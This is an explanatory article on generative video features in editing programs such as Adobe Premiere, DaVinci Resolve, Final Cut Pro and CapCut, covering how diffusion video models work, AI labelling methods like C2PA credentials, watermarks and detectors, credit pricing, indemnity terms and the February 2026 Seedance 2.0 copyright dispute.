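# Generative video in mainstream editing software

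## How generative video features and AI labels work

Video editing software lets a person cut recorded clips, arrange them in order on a timeline, adjust picture and sound, and export the result as a single file. Several of the most widely used programs now also have generative video features, which create new moving images. Adobe Premiere, CapCut, Canva, Google Vids and the creation tools inside YouTube all have them. A user types a description, supplies a still picture or selects a clip that ends too early, and the program returns footage that no camera recorded. Such footage is one kind of synthetic media, which is video, images or sound that AI has wholly or partly generated.

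An edited video can place a generated shot between two recorded ones, and viewers may be unable to tell which is which. Software makers, platforms and lawmakers have responded with several methods of marking AI footage. Products differ considerably in the features they offer and how they label the results, but most use the same few underlying techniques.

### How a model turns noise into a clip

Five seconds of 720p video at 24 frames per second contains about 120 frames, or more than 330 million colour values. *How does AI video generation work?* (Retta, 2026), written for Runway, a company that sells video models, explains that processing all of these values directly would take far too much computation. Current models therefore work on a compressed version. A network called a variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that compresses video into a small grid of numbers, known as the "latent"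 representation, and a decoder that turns such a grid back into frames.

In the open model that Tencent describes in its *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (2025), each cell of the grid represents a block of 16 by 16 pixels over four frames and holds 32 numbers. *FrameForge* (2026), an image-generation project that reuses the Tencent model, gives the general rule: 4f + 1 frames of 16h by 16w pixels become f + 1 latent frames of h by w cells. The 121 frames of a five-second clip therefore become 31 latent frames of 45 by 80 cells, or about 3.6 million numbers, roughly a ninetieth of the original. Some other models shrink the picture less. *Moving Alphabet* (2026), a study of training data, and *EgoEdit* (2025), an editing system, both report a factor of 8 in each picture dimension and 4 in time. The formula includes an extra frame because the encoders process the first frame by itself, which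 also lets them accept a photograph as a one-frame video.

Generation happens inside this grid. Most video models are diffusion models, which learn by undoing damage. Call the latent version of a real clip x₁ and a grid of pure random noise x₀. The training program mixes them,

x_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁,

with t somewhere between 0 (all noise) and 1 (the clean clip), and feeds the mixture to the network together with a caption. The network must output the direction that leads from the noise to the clip, x₁ − x₀, and training shrinks the squared difference between its output and the correct value. *VIVA* (2025), another editing system, sets out this method under its usual name, flow matching. To make a new clip, the program starts from fresh noise, gets a direction from the network, moves the grid a small step that way, and repeats. *EgoEdit* takes 40 steps. Rough shapes appear early and detail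 late. Retta describes an older variant, in which the network predicts the noise and the program subtracts it; for a user the two behave much alike.

The network is usually a transformer, the same broad design that language models use. At each step it relates the cells of the grid to one another, across the picture and across time, which keeps a face consistent from one second to the next. Most systems therefore process the whole clip at once instead of drawing one frame after another, according to MIT's *Hybrid AI model crafts smooth, high-quality videos in seconds*. In the standard design, the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of cells, so a clip twice as long needs four times as much.

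Generating video takes a lot of computation, which largely explains why these features produce such short clips. Tencent's model makes 5 to 10 seconds at 480p to 720p, and another network then enlarges the picture to 1080p. ByteDance's commercial model, which the company describes in *Seedance 2.0* (2026), makes 4 to 15 seconds, also at up to 720p. Researchers at MIT and Adobe have tried to reduce the computation with a system called CausVid, in which a slow model that generates the whole clip at once trains a fast one to predict the next frame.

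A text prompt and a reference frame can both guide the process. An encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers that the transformer uses at every step, so a more specific prompt constrains the whole run. Tencent's model uses one encoder for the scene and another only for lettering that should appear in the picture. A reference frame is an existing image that the generated footage should match. Tencent's model takes in this image in two ways. A compressed version stacked onto the noisy grid provides exact detail, and the output of an image-recognition network conveys what the image shows.

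The model's ability to use either depends on its training data. Tencent started with more than 10 million hours of raw video and kept about 800 million segments of 2 to 10 seconds, with machine-written captions. For image-to-video training, some captions describe only what changes after the first frame, which suggests that image-to-video prompts work best when they describe movement and not the appearance already shown in the image.

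The results still fail in recognisable ways. Retta lists hands with an extra finger, on-screen text that shifts between frames and mismatched reflections, and attributes them all to the model predicting likely pixels rather than simulating a physical scene.

### One model, five editing functions

An editing program may offer text to video, image to video, clip extension, object removal and restyling as separate buttons, but a single model can do all five. *VACE* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system from Alibaba, showed that this works if every request takes the same form: a text prompt, a sequence of frames, and a mask for each frame. The mask is a black-and-white map in which 1 means "generate this pixel" and 0 means "keep it".

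| Function | Frames the model receives | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Text to video | Blank frames only | 1 everywhere |
| Image to video | One still, then blanks | 0 on the still, 1 on the rest |
| Extending a clip | Existing frames, then blanks (or blanks first, to extend backwards) | 0 on existing frames, 1 on new ones |
| Replacing or removing an object | The whole clip | 1 over the object, 0 elsewhere |
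| Restyling | The whole clip, often reduced to depth, pose or outlines | 1 everywhere |

Training examples are easy to make under this scheme. Jiang and colleagues took ordinary clips and hid the middle, a single object, or everything but the first frame. They then used the original clip as the right answer. On their own benchmark of 480 samples across 12 tasks, the combined model performed about as well as specialised ones.

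When a user removes an object from a shot, such as a parked van, the model has to generate the wall behind it, which the camera never recorded. Restyling can replace every original pixel. A depth map, which records only how far away each point is, preserves the layout and movement of a street scene while the model generates every surface anew. Users can also add pictures of a particular face or object, which the model uses as references when it fills the masked area.

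Users no longer have to supply a mask. *VIVA* works from the source video and a written instruction. *UniVideo* (2025) uses the same kind of instruction for both generation and editing. It could change materials or surroundings in a video without explicit training on free-form video editing, because the skill carried over from image editing. *UNIC* (2025) can swap, delete and insert objects, restyle a video, and re-render a scene from a different camera path. *Seedance 2.0*, a commercial product, offers much of this. It accepts up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips as references, edits existing footage, extends it forwards or backwards, and generates sound along with the picture.

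A drawn mask explicitly marks the boundary between recorded and generated pixels, which matters for labelling. An instruction such as "make the jacket red" is more convenient, but the model has to work out the boundary and may redraw more than the jacket. ByteDance's evaluation scores how well the regions outside the edit are preserved, which suggests that they sometimes change.

### AI that only analyses or adjusts

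Editing programs also contain many AI features that create no footage. Transcription turns speech into text. Search compares a typed phrase with the clips in a project and returns the ones that fit. Colour matching shifts the recorded colour values of one shot towards those of another. Automatic masking outlines a person or a car and follows it through the shot, producing a map rather than a new picture. The *VACE* project by Jiang and colleagues combined generative and non-generative AI. Separate recognition and segmentation models found objects and tracked their outlines before the generative model filled anything in.

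A workable test for generation is whether the exported video contains picture content that no camera recorded. The test works well for most cases and badly for a few, including enlargement. Enlarging a picture by a fixed formula adds no new content, but the network that upscales Tencent's clips to 1080p is itself a diffusion transformer, and it adds texture and corrects distortions. Used on a recorded face, a tool of that kind would add pores and eyelashes that the lens did not resolve. A yes-or-no label handles such cases poorly because the difference between adjustment and generation is a matter of degree.

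### Visible labels

The simplest mark is a visible notice saying that AI played a part in making the video. A platform can show it next to the player, or an editor can put it in the picture. The Premiere add-on *AI Labelling*, from aescripts, keeps the notice on its own track and burns it into the video on export, so the master copy stays unmarked.

Keeping a clean master also weakens the label, because whoever controls the file decides whether the badge appears. Others can crop out the badge, cover it, or paint it out with the object-removal tools described above. They can also add one to a genuine recording, so a badge proves only that somebody chose to apply it. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report on marking methods, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) find that visible marks help set norms among honest users but offer little protection against anyone else.

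### Signed provenance data

Provenance data is information attached to a file about how, when and with what tools the file was made. Anyone can rewrite ordinary metadata, so the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains an open standard for signed provenance data, known publicly as Content Credentials. Microsoft, the BBC, Adobe, Arm, Intel and Truepic founded the coalition on 22 February 2021, according to *Interoperable Provenance Authentication of Broadcast Media* (2024).

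The standard's central object is the manifest, a package of statements called assertions. These can cover where and when the file originated, which edits followed, which tools made them, and whether an AI system performed a given step. The manifest of a video assembled from several sources lists each source as an "ingredient" and includes that ingredient's own manifest if it has one, so the record can branch. C2PA acknowledges in its explainer that the finished file does not usually contain the original ingredient, so nobody can recheck the ingredient later against its own manifest. The editing program checks it once, on import, and records the result.

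Tampering shows up through two pieces of standard cryptography:

1. The editing program runs the file through a hash function, which reduces it to a short string of digits. Changing a single bit of the input produces a completely different string.
2. The program puts the hash into the manifest, gathers the assertions into what C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification calls a claim, and signs the claim with a private key.
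3. A checking tool, or validator, later computes the hash again and compares it with the stored one. It also tests the signature against the matching public key and looks for the signer on a list of trusted parties.

The hashes differ if someone has altered the picture, and the signature check fails if someone has altered the manifest. A forger could write a new manifest but could not sign it as the original maker without that maker's key.

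A file can still lose its manifest, and most losses probably involve no malice. The manifest is normally stored inside the file, next to the picture data. A program that does not support the standard decodes the frames, compresses them again and writes a new file without copying the manifest. Copying it would not help, because the new file has different bytes and therefore a different hash. A program that supports the standard has to write a new manifest and list the old file as an ingredient. C2PA's remedy for lost manifests is to keep a copy online and find it through an invisible watermark in the picture or by comparing the picture with a database.

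A valid manifest shows that the holder of a particular key signed these statements about this exact file. Whether the statements are true depends on the signer. Young and colleagues distinguish between clips generated and signed on a company's own servers, which outsiders cannot easily tamper with, and exports signed on a personal computer, where the owner can modify the signing program. The exports therefore deserve less trust, even when the signature is valid.

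*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) argues that the standard misses even its own modest security goals. The hash can leave out parts of a file, so changes to those parts go unnoticed. Validators are not required to check whether a signer's certificate has been revoked. In one test, an AI image carried a signature from a Nikon camera whose certificate Nikon had revoked, and two approved validators gave opposite verdicts on it. Some genuine files also stop validating within about a year because certificates expire.

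Young and colleagues at Microsoft, which helped found C2PA, are more optimistic than Golaszewski and colleagues. Both teams accept the underlying cryptography. Golaszewski and colleagues find problems in the specifications as well as in the products, so a product can follow the standard faithfully and still fail to meet the security goals. Young and colleagues mainly blame poorly secured devices and the way validators and platforms display results. For everyday use, an intact manifest from a well-run cloud service is good evidence of which tool made a clip, but it is poor evidence in court or against an attacker with a stolen key.

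Accurate data can also mislead. Young and colleagues describe someone who takes a genuine photograph, uses a generative tool to change an insignificant corner, and receives a manifest that accurately records the use of AI. If a platform reduces that manifest to an "AI" badge, it discredits a real photograph. They suggest showing where in the frame the edit was made.

### Invisible watermarks

An invisible watermark is a signal hidden in the picture or sound that software can detect but people cannot see or hear. An encoder slightly changes the content as the model produces it or just afterwards, and a matching decoder looks for the pattern. Because the signal is part of the content, it does not depend on the file format. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark as designed to remain readable after cropping, compression or a screenshot.

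The watermark signal is small and may hold little more than an identifying number. A decoder finds only the marks it was built to find, so a negative result from one company's checker doesn't show whether another company's model made the footage. Skilled attackers can remove even good watermarks, sometimes by running the footage through another diffusion model, and can add them to authentic material. Young and colleagues also warn that a public decoder lets an attacker keep testing alterations until the mark disappears.

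Detecting a watermark is good evidence that the footage passed through a system that embeds that mark. It does not show how much of the footage is synthetic or what has happened to it since. The Microsoft team examined 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and database look-ups. Only 20 gave high confidence, and all of them depended on a matching C2PA hash. An ordinary editor might generate a clip, trim it, correct the colour and export it through a program without C2PA support. The watermark may well survive and lead back to the original manifest, but the hash will not match. The checker can then identify a likely origin but cannot verify the file in its current form.

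### Detectors

The last of the four methods is a detector, a model trained on real and generated footage to pick up statistical traces of generation. It is the only one that can be used on a clip whose maker never marked it.

A detector gives its answer as a probability. Young and colleagues speculate that Microsoft's in-house detectors might reach about 95% accuracy on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. They also cite research in which off-the-shelf image detectors stayed below 70% precision on hard test sets, and deliberate attacks reduced the share of fakes caught to below 30% in some cases.

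Even an accurate detector can produce many false positives when most clips are real. Suppose it correctly classifies 95% of both real and synthetic clips, and 50 clips in a batch of 1,000 are synthetic. It will flag about 47 of the synthetic clips and about 47 of the 950 real ones, so about half the clips it flags will be real. Partial edits, where the model has filled only a patch of the frame, are harder to detect than wholly generated video, and they make up much of what editing software produces. A detector's result can justify a closer look, but it can't prove on its own that a clip is real or synthetic.

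### What a missing mark means

No method of marking can show that an unmarked video is real, because a person may have cropped out the label, exported the video through software that drops manifests, or used a model that never marked its output. Tencent has published the weights of HunyuanVideo 1.5 and designed it to run on consumer graphics cards, so users can generate video at home and no company can require a mark.

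Missing Content Credentials also don't show that a video is untrustworthy, since most cameras in use do not sign their recordings. Young and colleagues worry that people who film human rights abuses without access to provenance tools will be disbelieved for that reason. In its explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials.

### From websites to the timeline, 2023–2025

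In 2023, generating video generally meant visiting a website. Runway's Gen-1, released that year, combined the structure of one video with the style of a prompt or image, and anyone who wanted to use the result in a longer piece had to download it and import it into an editor. OpenAI introduced Sora in February 2024 with high-definition samples up to a minute long. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* describes it as a latent diffusion model with a transformer, the combination that later models kept. Sora also reached the public as a website, in December 2024. By then Adobe was testing Generative Extend, which adds frames to a clip within the Premiere timeline, and it released the feature generally in April 2025. RightsTech's *How do AI models generate videos?* (September 2025), an extract from MIT Technology Review, notes that professional video makers could now insert these models into their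 workflows, while most people would still use them through an app or a website.

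## Adobe Premiere and its professional rivals

Adobe Premiere is one of the standard programs for editing films, television and online video, alongside Blackmagic Design's DaVinci Resolve and Apple's Final Cut Pro. Adobe added video generation to Premiere in two steps. Generative Extend, which entered public testing in October 2024, makes an existing clip a little longer. The Generative Media Tool, which reached the test version of Premiere in July 2026, creates a whole shot in an empty stretch of the timeline.

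### Generative Extend

Editors often need a good shot to run half a second longer, because the narrator is still speaking or a dissolve needs spare frames to overlap with the next shot. They have long slowed the clip down or frozen its last frame, which viewers sometimes notice. With Premiere's Generative Extend, the editor drags the end of the clip outwards and a model in the cloud generates frames to fill the added time. A label in the timeline marks the generated part, and right-clicking it brings up a command to generate it again.

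Adobe (2024) previewed the underlying Firefly Video Model that September and promised it would take the tedium out of post-production. According to Axios' *Adobe releases Firefly Video Model, adds AI tool to Premiere* (2024), the public test began on 14 October, when most of the video generators announced by OpenAI, Meta and Google were not yet broadly available.

For the test version, Adobe's *Generative Extend in Premiere Pro* (2024) lists a maximum of 2 seconds of new video and 10 seconds of new sound. The source had to be horizontal video at 1920 × 1080 or 1280 × 720 pixels, running at 12 to 30 frames per second, with 8-bit colour and standard dynamic range. The results were compressed H.264 files. ProVideo Coalition, a trade site for editors, advised against using the feature in projects where the editor works with small copies of the footage and swaps in the full-quality originals at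 the end.

In a reply to Adobe's announcement, one early user described trying to extend an interview shot so that the speaker would sit still for a moment after the last word. In the generated frames, the speaker kept talking. A model that continues a clip in the most likely way will tend to continue whatever is happening in it, and Adobe's tool took no text prompt, so the user could not ask for silence.

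In February 2025, Adobe still listed the feature as a beta and charged nothing for it. By 25 April, Adobe had dropped the beta label and added 4K support, and the feature remained free for a limited time. Adobe meters its AI features in generative credits. Its *Generative credits FAQ*, as updated on 27 November 2026, lists a price of 50 to 175 credits per second, depending on resolution and frame rate. Adding two seconds of 4K footage at 24 frames per second costs 300 credits.

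### The Generative Media Tool, step by step

The newer tool does not need a starting clip. Beier (2026), in *Adobe Premiere Beta Adds Generative Media Tool*, reported its arrival in the beta version in July. Subramaniam (2026), in *Generate and create directly in your timeline*, announced it for Premiere on 8 September. She labelled the music and background-sound functions as betas, but not the video function. Adobe has also dropped "beta" from the tool's name in its help menu.

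Suppose an editor is cutting a 50-minute documentary about a fishing town. The narrator describes the harbour before dawn, but nobody filmed it, so the video track has a five-second gap.

The editor picks the tool from the toolbar and drags across the gap, or double-clicks it. A floating panel called the "generative task bar" opens beside the gap, and the editor describes the shot there, for example "fishing boats at their moorings before sunrise, light fog, slow pan left". In *Premiere's new AI tools, explained by Adobe*, Adobe product specialist Anton Knoblach told Pennington that one sentence can now be enough, because working editors already have the vocabulary for describing shots.

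The editor next chooses reference frames, which can come from the film itself. According to *Video editing goes to AI with Resolve, Premiere* (Stark, 2026), these are typically the end of the previous clip and the start of the next. Knoblach said the frames help the new shot match the colour grade, lens characteristics, lighting and picture shape of the surrounding footage. For the harbour, the editor might choose a daytime shot of the same boats so that the model does not generate different ones.

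The editor then chooses a model. Premiere sets the resolution, aspect ratio and frame rate to the nearest values the model offers, and the panel shows how many credits the clip will use before generation starts. Premiere sends the prompt and frames to the cloud, and the generated clip appears in the gap.

The editor can trim, grade or move the generated clip like any other. The clip also carries an AI badge. According to Adobe's *Generative Media Tool (beta) FAQ*, clicking the badge reopens the panel with the original prompt and reference frames filled in, so the editor can change a few words and try again. Premiere keeps the results in a "Generation history" bin inside the project.

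An editor who tested the beta for ProVideo Coalition liked having all this in the timeline, because the alternative is moving clips back and forth between Premiere and a website. But the editor had mixed results, struggled to get truly useful footage even with reference frames, and wanted guidance on which model suited which job. At launch every video came as an H.264 file, while professionals generally want a format such as 10-bit ProRes, which leaves more room for colour work. Some of these problems may be outside Adobe's control, since the models determine much of the output.

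### Firefly or a partner model

Until 2025, Adobe built its generative features on its own Firefly models. That April, it added models from Google, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs to the Firefly app, which is separate from Premiere (PetaPixel, *Adobe Shockingly Welcomes Third-Party AI Models to the Creative Cloud*, 2025). In October, Google Cloud (2025) announced that its models would come to Premiere as well.

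On 4 December 2026, Adobe's list of partner models for generating video in Premiere included versions of Google's Veo and Gemini Omni, Luma's Ray, Kuaishou's Kling and ByteDance's Seedance 2.0. Subramaniam had named Runway as one of the tool's partners in September, but in the December list Runway's only model under Premiere is an image model, and its current video models are under Firefly. Several of the newest models, including Kling 4.0 and Seedance 2.5, are also listed under Firefly but not Premiere.

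Adobe withdrew OpenAI's Sora 2 and Runway's Aleph from its products on 23 July 2026, so an editor who reopens an old project may find the prompt still saved behind the AI badge but the model no longer available.

The table compares prices at 1080p, except for Runway. The third column shows how much video the 4,000 monthly credits of a Creative Cloud Pro subscription would buy if the editor spent them on nothing else.

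| Model | Credits per second | Video from 4,000 credits | Legal cover from Adobe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe Firefly | 100 | 40 seconds | Firefly indemnity, for listed features and eligible contracts |
| Google Veo 3.1 | 50 (temporary price) | 80 seconds | Partner-model cover, on certain plans |
| Kling 3.0 | 25 silent, 35 with sound | 160 or 114 seconds | None listed |
| Luma Ray3 | 125 | 32 seconds | None listed |
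| Seedance 2.0 | 180 | 22 seconds | None listed |
| Runway Gen-4.5 (720p, in Firefly) | 40 (temporary price) | 100 seconds | None listed |

Each rejected attempt uses as many credits as the one the editor keeps. Adobe refunds credits when a generation fails to finish, but not when the finished clip has errors, such as boats with two bows. If the harbour shot takes four tries with Veo, five seconds of film will use 1,000 credits, a quarter of the monthly allowance. Collins reports in *Adobe expands its pick-and-mix range of creative AI tools* that one eight-second Veo clip used 400 credits and came with unrequested Thai narration.

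People who subscribe to Premiere alone get far fewer credits. Individual plans taken out on or after 17 June 2025 include 25 credits a month, enough for one second of silent Kling 3.0 video or a quarter of a second of Firefly video at 1080p. Regular use therefore requires a bigger subscription or extra credits. In 2025, heise online's *Adobe Firefly supports new video model Luma AI Ray3* listed the Creative Cloud plan with 4,000 credits at $77.99 a month.

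#### Training data

Adobe's main argument for paying more for Firefly is its training data. The company says it trains Firefly on licensed and public-domain content, and calls the results "commercially safe". It makes no such promise for partner models. In its *AI Studio* guidance for users of its stock-media site, Adobe says it cannot verify what data other developers used to train their models or whether the output contains others' intellectual property. The Premiere FAQ likewise leaves editors to decide whether a partner model suits their project.

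Creative Bloq's *Adobe claims its AI tools are 'commercially safe'* raised this tension with Adobe. A spokesperson replied that partner models give customers a wider range of styles, and that Adobe never allows anyone to train generative models on what customers upload or create. That promise is useful to an editor with unreleased footage, but it doesn't address whether the partners had permission to use the films they trained their models on.

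Privacy also varies between models. Generating with Seedance 2.0, Kling 3.0 or Kling 3.0 Omni sends the prompt and reference files to the Chinese companies that developed them. Adobe says contracts and technical safeguards protect this material. The risk is small in the harbour example, but a producer whose reference frame shows a confidential witness would have good reason to choose another model or film something instead.

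Some partner models were also unavailable to business accounts in July 2026, because Adobe was still reviewing them for that use.

#### Who pays if somebody sues

Adobe offers an indemnity for Firefly, which is a promise to bear a customer's costs if a third party brings a legal claim over the output. Adobe (2024) listed the covered features in October 2024, the month Generative Extend entered testing. The list named five functions for images and lettering but none for video, and it did not include Premiere among the covered programs. Adobe (2025) is a newer list, so the 2024 one may no longer be accurate. To check its coverage, a production company would need to compare the current list with its own contract.

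Adobe's credits FAQ generally allows commercial use of output from beta features, but excludes it from the indemnity that eligible teams and enterprise customers receive. The amount the indemnity covers depends on the contract. Adobe's *Channel enablement deck* (2025), a presentation for resellers, shows limits from $10,000 to $3 million per asset.

Adobe introduced separate cover for partner models on 8 May (Adobe, 2026). It applies only under certain licences, and only to image and video models from Google and OpenAI that have left preview. It excludes Kling, Luma, Runway and Seedance.

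Even Adobe's coverage for Veo is poorly suited to film editing. *Creative Partner Model Supplemental Coverage* (2026) protects "unmodified" output and excludes claims that arise from combining that output with other material or from the customer's own inputs. Editors trim and grade clips, place them next to other clips, and supply reference frames. The coverage might still apply if a generated clip on its own copied somebody's film, but probably not if the claim depended on the edited sequence or a reference frame.

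### What the exported film records

A badge makes generated clips easy to spot in Premiere's timeline. The exported file that the audience receives has neither the badge nor the timeline, and Adobe has changed what goes into that file several times.

Adobe's *Now in Beta* (2024) introduced Content Credentials to Premiere in July 2024, with a notice that the export would include them if the sequence contained material from Adobe's AI. That October, the announcement of Generative Extend described them as an option in the export settings. In November 2025, an Adobe product manager told users to opt in at export (Francis-Crossman17221443, 2025, in *Now in Beta*). By then, editors could also use the feature to attach their verified name, social accounts and a request that AI developers not train on the work.

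Adobe's rules on C2PA data became stricter in August 2026. Its *Generative AI content transparency* states that the company now attaches this data automatically to content generated or edited with its AI tools, including supported third-party models, and that users cannot turn this off. Adobe attributes the change to new transparency laws. The document mainly concerns Adobe's marketing software for large businesses, but it names Creative Cloud, which includes Premiere, as part of the same rollout.

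Adobe's instructions for Premiere, updated on 9 September, are compatible with that. When a sequence contains one or more clips from Adobe's AI, Premiere notifies the editor that the export will include Content Credentials. The export window still has a checkbox, which adds the editor's identity and preferences.

#### The harbour documentary

Suppose the finished fishing-town film has two generated passages: the five-second harbour shot, and two seconds added with Generative Extend to hold a view of the fish market under the narration. Together they last seven seconds, or about 0.23% of the 3,000-second film.

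The editor exports an MP4. According to Adobe's description of the automatic data, the file can record:

- the name and version of the AI system, and the model used
- whether the AI generated or edited the content
- the date and time
- a unique identifier for that use of the AI

The picture does not change, and no notice appears on screen unless the producers add one. A viewer with the original file could upload it to Adobe's Inspect tool, which Adobe recommends for checking exports, and learn that the film was made partly with generative AI.

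The viewer would have a harder time finding out which part. None of the fields that Adobe lists gives a position in the film. Adobe says that in its business applications, a new file made from several sources keeps each source's history. If Premiere does the same, the viewer might find a separate entry for the harbour clip, with its model and date, and could perhaps guess which shot it was. The entry still would not show that the clip appears at minute 23, and someone who doubted the film's main interview could not use the credentials alone to rule out generated footage in it.

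Recorded footage usually comes with less information about its origin than generated footage does. Adobe's software lists imported media as being of unknown origin when its history is uncertain, according to Fast Company Middle East. The exported record for a 50-minute video may therefore contain more detail about seven seconds of generated footage than about the rest.

The production company has a much better record of how a film was made than the audience does. The project file contains the prompts, reference frames and discarded versions, and the badges show which clips came from a model. A broadcaster or festival that cares which clips were generated would do better to ask for a list made from the project than to inspect the finished film.

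#### Can the editor leave it out?

Adobe's current software apparently has no setting for disabling Content Credentials in the MP4s it makes. Adobe's rules for generative AI also forbid users to remove, alter or disable the credentials, and allow the company to close the accounts of people who break the rules.

Premiere attaches C2PA credentials to MP4, QuickTime MOV and AVI video. MXF, a format that broadcasters commonly require for finished programmes, is not among the supported formats, and a user asked Adobe about it on the company's forum in March 2026. A documentary could therefore have credentials in its web copy but not in its television copy, even if nobody tried to hide anything. Passing the MP4 through a program that does not support C2PA would also remove them.

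Adobe does not add the data retroactively to AI material from before the August 2026 release, although clips from apps that already attached the data keep it. Documentaries can take years to finish, so some will mix generated shots that carry the data with others that don't.

Checking the embedded data has become somewhat easier. In November 2025, an Adobe employee conceded on the forum that Premiere could show only a very small part of it. According to Adobe, the April 2026 version of Media Encoder, the companion program many editors use for exports, shows a summary listing what it will embed before the export starts. The exception for standard editing in EU law determines whether the two-second market extension needs a mark.

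### What editors want it for, and what worries them

Adobe presents this as a way to remove interruptions. Knoblach gives the example of a commercial in which every clip but one is perfect. He said he would previously have searched a stock library, dropped the idea or sent a team to film again, but now he can generate the shot. He also told Pennington that Adobe was "not trying to automate taste or artistic judgment".

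ProVideo Coalition's reviewer expected a narrower use. The tool seemed best for placeholders for shots not yet filmed, and perhaps for quick supplementary footage. Generated sound effects looked more useful to many editors than generated pictures. The reviewer found Generative Extend useful but tried to avoid it, and had resorted to it only a couple of times on real projects. The reviewer predicted that people making social media videos would use the new tool constantly, while editors of network series would probably not touch it and might be told not to. This is one editor's experience, but the reviewer works to deadlines and does not sell AI credits.

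Subramaniam cites Adobe's 2026 *Creators' Toolkit Report*, in which nearly nine in ten creators said that tools like Adobe's speed up the growth of their business or audience. An overwhelming majority also wanted to make the final creative decisions themselves. Adobe sells the kind of product the growth figure promotes, and the figure relies on users' own beliefs about what happened to their businesses. It does not separate video generation from other AI tools or show how those businesses would have grown without them. The finding about creative control is easier to believe because it is less useful to Adobe as advertising.

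The common worry about craft is that editors will accept whatever a model produces instead of looking for the right shot. Adobe replies that the editor still writes the prompt, chooses among results and can change every clip. That is true, but an editor who searches 40 hours of rushes for a cutaway sometimes finds something better than the shot they had in mind, whereas a prompt only returns what the editor described. The cost of retries also gives editors a reason to accept a clip they aren't fully happy with.

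Adobe's answer to concerns about jobs focuses too much on editors. Computer Graphics World's *Adobe and Runway partner to deliver the next generation of AI video* gives the company's view that AI is "a tool for, not a replacement of, human creativity", and Pennington reports that Adobe does not intend to replace editors. In Knoblach's own example, however, the saving comes from not buying stock footage or sending out a crew. An editor may become more productive, but the camera operator who would have filmed the missing shot loses a day's work, even if people still make the creative decisions.

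The objection seems strongest for documentaries. Adobe's October 2024 announcement had already suggested extending a documentary's supplementary footage to fit a voiceover. Many people will see no harm in extending a view of a fish market by two seconds, but using the same tool on a face is harder to defend. In the forum user's test, the model showed an interviewee still speaking after the real person had stopped. Even a generated pause can suggest hesitation or regret that the person never showed. The harbour shot raises a different problem, because documentary viewers will usually assume they are seeing the actual place.

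Adobe discloses generated video through an icon on the clip and Content Credentials in the file. These help someone investigating the film later but do little for a television viewer, who sees neither. A caption or a change of visual style would tell viewers that the footage is generated, but Premiere leaves both to the filmmakers.

### DaVinci Resolve and Final Cut Pro

The other two programs use AI mostly on existing footage. DaVinci Resolve 21.1, which Stark covered in September 2026, can take instructions from an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. The assistant can organise a project, change settings, start a render, assemble highlights from a long video and remove unwanted clips, but none of these tasks creates new images. The chat service interprets the request in the cloud, while the editing runs on the user's computer.

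Resolve's established AI functions also include transcription, separating voices from background noise, and automatic masking (Magic Mask). Super Scale, which enlarges the picture, and Speed Warp, which creates slow motion by inventing frames between the recorded ones, fall between adjustment and generation, although the recorded frames tightly constrain what they can add. One function, the AI Set Extender, is generative. Blackmagic introduced it with Resolve 20 in 2025, and it fills blank areas of a picture with new scenery from a text prompt. It can widen a set, but it does not produce an independent shot as Premiere's tool does.

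Apple has been more cautious with generative video. Final Cut Pro 11, released in November 2024, added automatic captions and a Magnetic Mask that isolates people and objects without a green screen. The January 2026 update added search for spoken words and visual content, and beat detection for cutting to music. Final Cut's smooth slow motion generates in-between frames, much as Resolve's does. The program can also use Image Playground, Apple's image generator, but that makes stylised stills. Neither release added video generation from prompts, so an editor who wanted the missing harbour in Final Cut would have to generate it elsewhere and import the file, as Premiere's users did before July 2026.

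## CapCut and the Seedance models

CapCut, a video editor used mainly for short social media clips, belongs to ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. ByteDance also runs a sister app, Jianying, in China, where separate labelling rules apply. ByteDance makes both CapCut and the Seedance video models, whereas most of the video models in Premiere come from companies other than Adobe. It began releasing Seedance 2.0 in CapCut in March 2026, and on 31 July it announced that Seedance 2.5 would start reaching CapCut users within a week.

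Seedance 2.0 was one of the best video models available that spring. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reported that it came first or second on two leaderboards that rank models by blind votes. On one, Arena, it had a preliminary score of 1,460 for text to video, against 1,444 for Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0. With a lead this small, voters would prefer Seedance about 52 times in 100.

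### The dispute of February 2026

ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 in China in the second week of February. Users of Jianying got it first, and the company promised it to CapCut users soon afterwards, according to TechSpot (2026). On 11 February the Irish director Ruairí Robinson posted a clip of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop, which neither actor had performed. Robinson wrote that it had taken a two-line prompt. Rhett Reese, a screenwriter known for the *Deadpool* films, responded, "It's likely over for us." The Australian Computer Society (ACS) also described a clip in which Bryan Cranston seemed to play Walter White again.

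TechRadar's *'This is unacceptable'* reported that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected to the use of its members' likenesses. The studios' letters concentrated on the characters and films they own, which do not include Cruise's likeness.

On 12 February, Charles Rivkin, head of the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the trade body of the major Hollywood studios, accused ByteDance of launching the service "without meaningful safeguards against infringement" (TheWrap, *Disney Hits ByteDance With Cease-and-Desist*). Disney sent a cease-and-desist letter the next day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Disney's lawyer, David Singer, who called the model's use of Disney characters, including Spider-Man, Darth Vader and Peter Griffin, a "virtual smash-and-grab". Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony sent their own letters within a week.

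ByteDance answered that it respected intellectual property. In a statement quoted by Screen Daily, it promised stronger safeguards against unauthorised use of protected works and likenesses "by users". The MPA rejected the phrase "by users", arguing in a letter of 20 February quoted by ArcaMax that ByteDance itself had trained the model on the studios' films without consent and then released it without guardrails. The association had never before sent a cease-and-desist letter to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). The MPA gave ByteDance until 27 February to list in writing the steps it had taken.

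The disagreement over who was responsible affects how much CapCut can fix with filters. Filtering what users type and upload could solve most of the problem if the users were at fault. But it wouldn't fix the violation if ByteDance broke the law by training on the films, because the model has still learned what Darth Vader looks like.

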